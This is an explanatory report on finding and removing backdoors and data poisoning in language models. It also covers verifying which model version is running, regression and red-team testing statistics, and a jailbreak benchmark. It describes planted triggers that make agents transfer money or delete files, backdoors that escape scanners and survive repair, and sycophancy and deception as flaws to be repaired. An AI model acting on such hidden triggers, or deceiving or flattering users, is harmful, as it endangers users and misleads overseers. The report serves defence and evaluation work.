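A backdoor is much easier to remove once the developer knows its trigger. Microsoft's scanner searches for triggers by exploiting models' tendency to memorise their training data, especially the poisoned examples. It prompts the model with the formatting marks that normally structure a conversation, which can make the model reproduce some of those examples. The scanner then picks out suspicious phrases and tests whether they distort the model's attention or make its output unusually predictable. The developer needs access to the weights but doesn't need to know what the backdoor does.

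*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights.

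Backdoors without a fixed trigger phrase may be harder to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm about Harry Potter. They then tested whether the model would leak the trigger in its own text, which one backdoor scanner relies on. Only one of 512 short texts sampled from the model was related to the trigger, and that text wouldn't have activated the backdoor. The researchers didn't test the complete scanner.

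### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Another approach is to plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope of also removing the unknown backdoor. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes this because different backdoors for the same task can cause very similar changes inside a model.

Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor often suppressed others. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other types.

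To explain the difference, they measured how much each removal changed each part of the model, then added up the part-by-part differences between two removals to get a distance. Suppose removing backdoor A changes three parts by 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and removing backdoor B changes them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, so the distance is 0.2. When this distance was small, removing one backdoor could also suppress the other.

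In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried the approach in 115 experiments on an agent with 8 billion weights. The triggers included place names, languages and a formal tone, and the actions they set off included transferring money and deleting files. Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the original in about 56% of cases. In other cases, the original survived at least partly, or its trigger now set off the second backdoor's action.

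The team then trained the agent to stop acting on the second backdoor. After this training, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 results. The more reliable version of the training, which taught the agent to carry on with the user's task, succeeded in 21 of 22 cases but also reduced the agent's success on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

Attackers can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When a model had two to four backdoors, planting another erased only about 36% of them. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of a repaired model, although the model behaved normally. The repair may have stopped the trigger from causing the harmful action while leaving the model able to recognise it.

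These results are promising for a defender who knows nothing about the backdoor, but the models were small and the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves. Huang and colleagues didn't test backdoors designed to survive repeated fine-tuning, though they cite other work on them.

### Editing the weights

Editing tries to change only the part of the model that causes the flaw. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) defines a successful repair precisely. Let x be an ordinary prompt, τ(x) the same prompt with the trigger added, p the flawed model's probabilities for each answer, and p′ the edited model's. Then

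p′(answer | τ(x)) ≈ p(answer | x) and p′(answer | x) ≈ p(answer | x).

The edited model should therefore ignore the trigger and otherwise behave as before. The method assumes that the developer already knows the trigger.

Weight orthogonalisation edits a layer's weights so that the layer can't produce activations in a chosen direction. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the trigger's signal lies in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The activation (2, 1) contains 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 units of that signal. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which contains none. Editing the weights has this effect on every input, so the model also loses any useful information it carried in the same direction.

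Choosing the direction is difficult because the part of a model that detects a trigger may not control the response. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion weights in which a trigger switched the language of the output. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the language switch. Turning off other features, in the main stream of activations that runs between layers, suppressed it. A developer who edits the first features that respond to the trigger could therefore leave the backdoor working.

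### Unlearning poisoned data

Unlearning starts from the training data rather than the model's internal parts. The developer identifies the bad examples and tries to turn the model into the one that training would have produced without them. Some methods continue training on the remaining data. Others reverse the updates that came from the bad examples, or weaken the weights most closely connected with them.

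*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights. The conditions were favourable, since each method received every poisoned example and could use up to 10% of the computation of the original training. No method removed every kind of poison, and methods that worked on one kind of model often didn't work on the other.

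The methods differed widely in how well they repaired damage from poison that lowers overall accuracy. In one test on CIFAR-10 images, the poison had reduced the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. Continued training on clean data raised accuracy to 86.7%, while reversing the updates from the poisoned examples lowered it to 10%, no better than guessing among the ten classes. But continued training typically failed to remove poison aimed at particular images, even when the model's accuracy was close to normal.

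Pawelczyk and colleagues also devised a test for traces that don't affect accuracy. They added faint random noise to some training images and recorded it. After unlearning, they calculated

I = (g · ξ) / (ε ‖g‖),

where ξ is the noise added to an image, ε is its typical size, and g is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the original image. If the model retains no trace of the noise, the scores average about zero. A standard test had made most of the methods look successful, but this one showed that none had completely removed the poisoned images' influence.

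The effects of poisoned training examples may be hard to remove for two reasons. First, poisoned examples may move the model's weights further than ordinary ones do, so undoing the change takes more training than the budget allows. Second, they may move the weights in directions that clean examples hardly affect, so further training on clean data can't reverse the change. Experiments with simple regression models supported both explanations, but they are only indirect evidence about large networks.

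Newer methods do less damage. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) introduced one for cases where the developer has found only some of the poison. It lowered accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on. But *MUBox* (2025) found that how well unlearning removes poison still varies significantly with the type and setting of the attack, so a developer can't assume that a method that worked on one attack will work on another.

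### Retraining on cleaned data

Retraining from scratch eliminates the influence of every example the developer removes from the training data, but it is the most expensive repair because the developer has to repeat pre-training, fine-tuning and safety testing. The 50-model ensemble described earlier is a partial exception, because only the members that learned from poisoned examples need retraining, each on about a fiftieth of the data.

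Retraining can still fail if some of the bad data remains. In experiments in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, manipulating 1% of the training data harmed the model, and retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples didn't remove the harm. The finding that about 250 documents can create a backdoor helps explain this. If an attacker planted 2,000 documents and the developer found 80% of them, the new model could learn the same backdoor from the remaining 400.

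Unlearning sometimes works better than retraining in this situation. In the same experiments, a method called Selective Synaptic Dampening removed one type of backdoor when the developer had identified only 10% of the manipulated data. This probably worked because the known and unknown examples shared a trigger and so affected many of the same weights. But the method was also one of the eight that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, so it isn't dependable against other kinds of poison.

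Cleaning the training data doesn't help if the flaw came from the training goal. For example, OpenAI thinks that a reward based on users' ratings contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. Retraining on cleaned data with the same reward could make the model sycophantic again.

### When a repair breaks something else

A repair can raise a model's average accuracy while breaking cases that used to work. A case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong is called a negative flip. The negative flip rate is

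NFR = (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all cases tested).

Suppose a bank tests two versions of its fraud model on the same 1,000 payments.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, but 50 of the new version's 70 errors are on payments the old version handled correctly, a negative flip rate of 50 / 1,000 = 5%. A customer whose monthly rent payment is among those 50 will see the update as a new fault.

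The change in accuracy is the share of cases fixed minus the share broken, here 8% − 5% = 3%. The bank would see the same gain if the new version fixed 30 payments and broke none, or fixed 100 and broke 70. To tell these apart, it has to compare the two versions case by case.

Retraining is likely to cause more negative flips (inputs the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) than light fine-tuning, because it doesn't start from the old weights. If the old model had 90% accuracy, the retrained model had 93%, and their errors were independent, the expected negative flip rate would be 0.9 × 0.07, or 6.3%. The actual rate would probably be lower, since models trained on similar data tend to make similar errors.

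A developer can reduce negative flips by adding cases the old version got right to the new version's training data. But the more closely the new version imitates the old one, the more likely it is to keep the old one's flaws.

### Automated repair of known flaws

Developers may be able to repair many flaws quickly if they can measure them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the models they repaired had about 2 to 7 billion weights.

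Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five tests, and the agents used the scores to improve their next proposals. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so a full run cost up to about $960, plus the processors for training.

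The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the repair achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

If a model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and a perfect score is 1, the repair has closed a quarter of the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions across the three tests. That mean is zero if any of the fractions is zero, so a method couldn't succeed by improving the scores on only two tests.

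For all ten problems, the top-ranked method also improved the model on another test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The selected methods also made the models safer in nearly all the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues compared these methods with proposals from 28 experienced human researchers on seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents had an advantage because only they could revise their ideas after seeing the results.

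A small amount of training also greatly improved a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't had most of its alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Published training procedures for open models use hundreds of thousands of examples or more. But the 65% was measured on the same kind of simulated conversations that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, and covers only the ten behaviours.

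These results are good evidence that some learned flaws are not difficult to reduce, but they don't show that the repairs eliminated the flaws. In two further runs on sycophancy, for example, the complete system closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

The repairs may have caused damage that the tests missed. The study rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's average score in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but a method could pass this check and still cause many negative flips or harm an ability that nobody measured. Repairing one kind of bad behaviour can also worsen another, so in the experiment on Opus 4.8 the team rejected training data that made any of the ten behaviours significantly worse.

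Hidden flaws are harder for the agents to repair because the agents need a test to check whether a repair is working. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare failures may have no such test, and that some may appear only after an agent has worked for days. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on tasks that are hard for people to check, automated research could contain serious errors that nobody notices, leaving developers wrongly confident that a model is safe.

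A flaw is hard to remove when the test questions don't reveal it. Suppose a model behaves perfectly except when it sees a secret trigger, and none of the test questions contains that trigger. Its original score is already perfect, so the scoring formula gives 0 / 0, and the agents have no room to improve the score.

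## How can an operator tell that a system has recovered?

After a failover, rollback or repair, an operator needs to know which version of the system is running and whether it still has the flaw. A company that runs its own weights can check the version by comparing digital fingerprints, but one that rents a model usually has to rely on what the provider tells it. Neither can prove that the flaw is gone, because tests can show only that it occurs below a certain rate on the kinds of input tested.

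### Which version is running?

A provider can change a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as an undisclosed change that materially affects users. They examined nine developers that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and scored only what an outsider could find.

| What an outsider could find | Developers (out of 9) |
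|---|---|
| Dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 |
| Published safety measurements | 7 |
| Documentation on how to request one fixed version | 5 |
| A list of the versions that general names currently point to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1 |
| A way to check that the model answering is the one evaluated | 0 |

Anthropic was the only developer that named the exact version, but it met the criterion only partly because some of its figures came from other internal versions. A single model name can refer to many versions. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases in 19 months.

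A single rater assigned the scores, though a co-author audited the evidence. The zero in the last row means that a customer can't confirm that published safety test results apply to the model it is using. Most developers publish a good deal of safety testing, so the zero doesn't mean that they neglect it.

Dated names, which are supposed to refer to one fixed version, also don't reliably identify a single configuration. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same prompt with the same settings to six OpenAI model names over two months and collected 69,600 responses. Each response carried a code that, according to OpenAI, identifies the configuration that produced it. The responses from each name carried between 37 and 223 different codes, rather than the single code expected from a fixed configuration. The four dated names had 37,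 77, 129 and 163.

The models' behaviour may not have changed that often. A new code may reflect a change in hardware or software that doesn't affect the answers, and OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the code depends on. Either way, customers can't use the code to prove that they are back on a particular version of the model.

A repair can also be hard to verify without knowing which versions of the model were involved. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it is still unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed as the fix.

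### Proving which version is running

The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents, so a customer who recorded the hash of a tested version can request that version again. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at the other companies they examined.

They also propose rules for what should happen after a change. A large shift in a model's abilities or refusals would require a new safety evaluation. A smaller drift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation, and any change to a prompt, filter or routing rule would go into a public log. They offer their thresholds only as illustrations and acknowledge that providers could tune systems to behave well on the chosen prompts.

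Ristea and Mavroudis describe a stronger method called attestation. The provider runs the model in a protected part of the hardware, which signs each answer with a key tied to a record of the exact weights and settings. Any change to them produces a different record. Attestation requires the provider's cooperation and equipment that few AI services have, and it fails if a dishonest provider controls the whole signing process.

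Customers can look for changes without the provider's help. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports a test in which researchers queried 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities the models gave for a single token. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two said they couldn't share details.

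Many services don't reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method that needs only the output text. It uses prompts for which the model is nearly equally likely to choose either of two tokens, because even a tiny change to the model can then noticeably alter how often it chooses each one. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method. With either method, an operator can detect that something has changed, but not whether a flaw has returned.

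An operator also needs its own records. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping the model version fixed and logging it with every decision. For a chatbot, the log should also include the versions of the prompt and filters.

### Regression tests

A regression test checks that what used to work still works. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of these tests covering the system's main tasks and past failures. The operator reruns the set whenever the model, the prompt or the retrieval system changes, then accepts the new version or rolls it back. The wording of the answers may differ, but a new factual error or a weakened refusal counts as a failure.

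Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one attempt per prompt isn't enough to tell whether a system has recovered. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from a small Llama model with the majority of 20 answers per prompt. The single answer led to a different verdict from the majority on about 7.5% of prompts. With three answers per prompt, this fell to about 5%.

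*RADE* (2026) adds a simple measure of what a repair has changed:

D = (requests on which the two versions choose different outcomes) / (all requests tested),

where an outcome is a type of response, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. Suppose the repaired version refuses 12 of 1,000 requests that the flawed one answered, and answers eight that the flawed one refused. D is then 20 / 1,000, or 2%, and staff can inspect those 20 cases. The measure misses a correct answer that has become a wrong one, so the operator also has to score the answers themselves. It has to do this case by case, because a better average can hide negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single warning sign that reliably predicts which cases an update will break.

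Passing these tests means little if none of them measures the fault, as OpenAI found with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a repaired model passes 3,000 tests, chosen at random from the requests it normally receives. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

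(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

At a million requests a day, the model could therefore still fail up to 1,000 times a day. The rule of three approximates the upper limit on the failure rate as about 3 / n after n tests without a failure. Kaur (2026) applies this rule to AI safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

| Tests, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate | Possible failures per million requests |
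|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The first row uses the size of AdvBench, a widely used collection of 520 harmful requests. Kaur argues that such collections are still useful for detecting common failures. A model that failed 1% of the time would pass all 520 tests only about 0.5% of the time, while one that failed 0.1% of the time would pass them all 59% of the time.

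The upper limit is higher when tests resemble one another. Suppose the 3,000 tests consist of 300 requests with ten variations each, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 1,580 independent tests and raises the limit to roughly 0.19%.

Showing that a repaired model is better than the flawed one can take even more tests. According to Kaur, an operator needs about 3,700 tests of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

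### When an attacker chooses the inputs

The 0.1% limit applies only to requests like those in the test. Suppose a model has a backdoor triggered by a phrase found in one of every ten million ordinary requests. The chance that 3,000 random tests include the phrase is about 0.03%, so the model will almost certainly pass. At a million ordinary requests a day, the backdoor will be triggered about once every ten days. But an attacker who knows the phrase can put it in every request and make the model fail every time.

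To test a repair against attackers, the operator has to let them adapt to the repaired version and attack it in new ways, as well as rerunning the reported attacks.

According to Kaur, an expert who tries 100 prompts and learns from each has run one test, not 100. A second test requires someone to start again without the first expert's results. To interpret a test that finds no flaw, the operator also needs to know how often such a test succeeds against a model that has the flaw. After a repair, the operator can measure this rate by running such tests on the old version.

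Suppose a campaign succeeds 90% of the time if the flaw remains, and 10% of the time, through some other weakness, if the flaw is gone. Before testing, the operator considers the two cases equally likely. A campaign then fails. The chance of that was 10% if the flaw remains and 90% if it is gone, so the odds are now 9 to 1 that it is gone. A second independent failure raises the odds to 81 to 1.

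If campaigns succeeded 85% of the time even without the flaw, one failure would raise the odds only to 1.5 to 1. An attack that usually succeeds is therefore a good test only if it succeeds much less often on sound models. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and real ones may be hard to measure. The 90% may also be too optimistic, because a partly repaired flaw is probably harder to find than the original.

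### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

A standard benchmark can help an operator check whether known attacks still work. The industry group MLCommons published one in October 2026, which Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) describe in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. In its paired design, each model receives 264 harmful requests in plain form, and then the same requests rewritten with known jailbreak methods. An automated judge assesses both sets of answers by the same rules.

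The Resilience Gap measures how much less safe the model becomes under attack. It is the share of safe answers to the plain requests minus the share for the rewritten ones. Across eight models with openly released weights, the average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

| Subject of the request | Unsafe answers, plain | Unsafe answers, rewritten | Resilience Gap (points) |
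|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

An operator needs to see both how often a model gives unsafe answers to plain requests and how often it does so under attack. A test with only plain requests would have made the models look very safe on violent crimes. The gap between the two rates isn't enough either, because it can shrink when a model gets worse. If a repair left unsafe answers under attack at 20% but raised those to plain requests from 10% to 18%, the gap would shrink from ten points to two.

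Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, so their gaps were negative. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether these models recognised the attacks or failed to understand the rewritten requests, or whether the judge misread the answers. The three smallest models had a much larger average gap, about 21 points, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

The judge is a serious weakness. On a sample that people had labelled, it passed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If it had flagged that share of safe answers in the benchmark, the reported rate of unsafe answers would have been higher than 18.65%. Its error rates on the benchmark must have been different, so readers can't use the sample to correct the published results.

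The benchmark also covers only single messages with known attacks, and none of the attacks adapts to the model's replies. It is a useful regression test for jailbreaks, but a good score is weak evidence that a repaired model would withstand a determined attacker.

### The same model with a different prompt

A repaired model may pass its lab tests and fail in the operator's product because the product gives it a different system prompt (its standing instructions). Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested this on seven models with three jailbreak methods. They prepared the attacks against each model in its default state, then changed only the system prompt. The new prompts described personalities and weren't meant to affect safety.

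For 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five new prompts made the attack more successful than in the default state. In the most extreme case, a prompt describing a conscientious personality raised the success rate on a small Llama 2 model from 2% to 58%. The same prompt had little or no effect on the other two attacks against that model. Some prompts also made attacks less successful. On a Llama 3.1 model, one prompt reduced an attack's success rate from 54% to 2%.

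Ordinary job descriptions had similar effects. On a larger Llama 2 model, an attack succeeded 14% of the time by default, 64% when the prompt asked the model to act as a philosophy tutor, and 4% when it asked for a performance engineer. No personality was consistently safe or dangerous, so an operator can't choose a safe prompt from a general list.

Without a jailbreak, none of the harmful requests succeeded under any of the prompts in the main experiment, so testing with plain requests would not have revealed the problem. The models were small and fairly old, and current ones may be more stable. Even so, it takes little effort to test a repaired model with the product's own prompts, and to repeat the attacks when those prompts change.

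### Returning to service in stages

While the fallback model is answering users, the operator can send copies of their requests to the repaired model and compare the two models' answers. Staff can then concentrate on the requests where the models disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both models may make the same mistake. If the repaired model is an agent, the operator has to block its actions during the comparison, or it may repeat what the fallback model has already done, such as sending an email.

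The operator can next give the repaired model a small share of real traffic, and use the rule of three to estimate how long this stage should last. If a service receives a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the repaired model, the model answers 10,000 a day. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.01%, the operator needs 30,000 answers without a failure. That takes three days if people or software reliably check every answer, but a month if staff can check only 1,000 a day.

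Customers of a hosted model can use similar checks before they accept a provider's update. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) proposes that customers write down how the model is allowed to behave, test it separately for each kind of risk, and block any update that fails. This works only if the provider lets customers keep using the old version in the meantime.

### Recovery times and rehearsals

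An operator should record three times for each incident, because each affects users differently.

| Time | Starts when | Ends when | What users experience meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| To detect | The fault begins | Staff or a monitor notice it | Faulty answers that nobody is dealing with |
| To switch | Somebody or something notices the fault | The fallback model takes over | Faulty answers |
| To repair | Somebody or something notices the fault | The repaired version passes its tests | After the switch, a possibly weaker model |

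Suppose a fault produces 50 bad answers an hour, the operator takes ten hours to detect it, and the switch takes another half-hour. Users receive 525 bad answers. Halving the time to switch would prevent about 12 of them, while halving the time to detect would prevent 250.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs AI models. Automatic monitors detected 74% of them before customers reported a problem. A quarter of the incidents in April took more than about 32 hours to bring under control, measured from the start of the fault, and a quarter of those in May took more than about 49 hours.

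Staff rerouted traffic to a working service in only seven of the 156 incidents. Ranganathan and colleagues regard this as one of the quickest remedies and recommend automating more of it. Staff changed code or settings in 44 incidents, and these fixes took the longest. In almost half of the incidents, they only watched, often because the problem cleared up by itself.

These incidents were mostly timeouts, overloads and crashes, and about three-quarters produced an explicit server error. A learned flaw usually produces no error message and may need new training to repair, so detection and repair are likely to take longer. Operators also can't just reuse a recovery-time target from their other software. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), also about Microsoft, found that the time needed to control an incident differed significantly between language-model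 services and other cloud services.

Rehearsals matter because a fallback model may sit almost unused for months. Its access key may expire, its answer format may no longer suit the rest of the system, or it may have too little computing capacity for full traffic. Monitors can miss such faults. Ranganathan and colleagues found that low traffic could delay detection, and they recommend alert thresholds that adjust to traffic volume.

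In a rehearsal, the operator can feed the monitor known bad answers, let the system switch a share of real traffic to the fallback, and time each step. The operator should then practise returning to the main model, including checking which version is running. The measured switching time should be fairly realistic, but the detection time will probably be shorter than in a real failure, because the operator chose a fault it already knew how to recognise.
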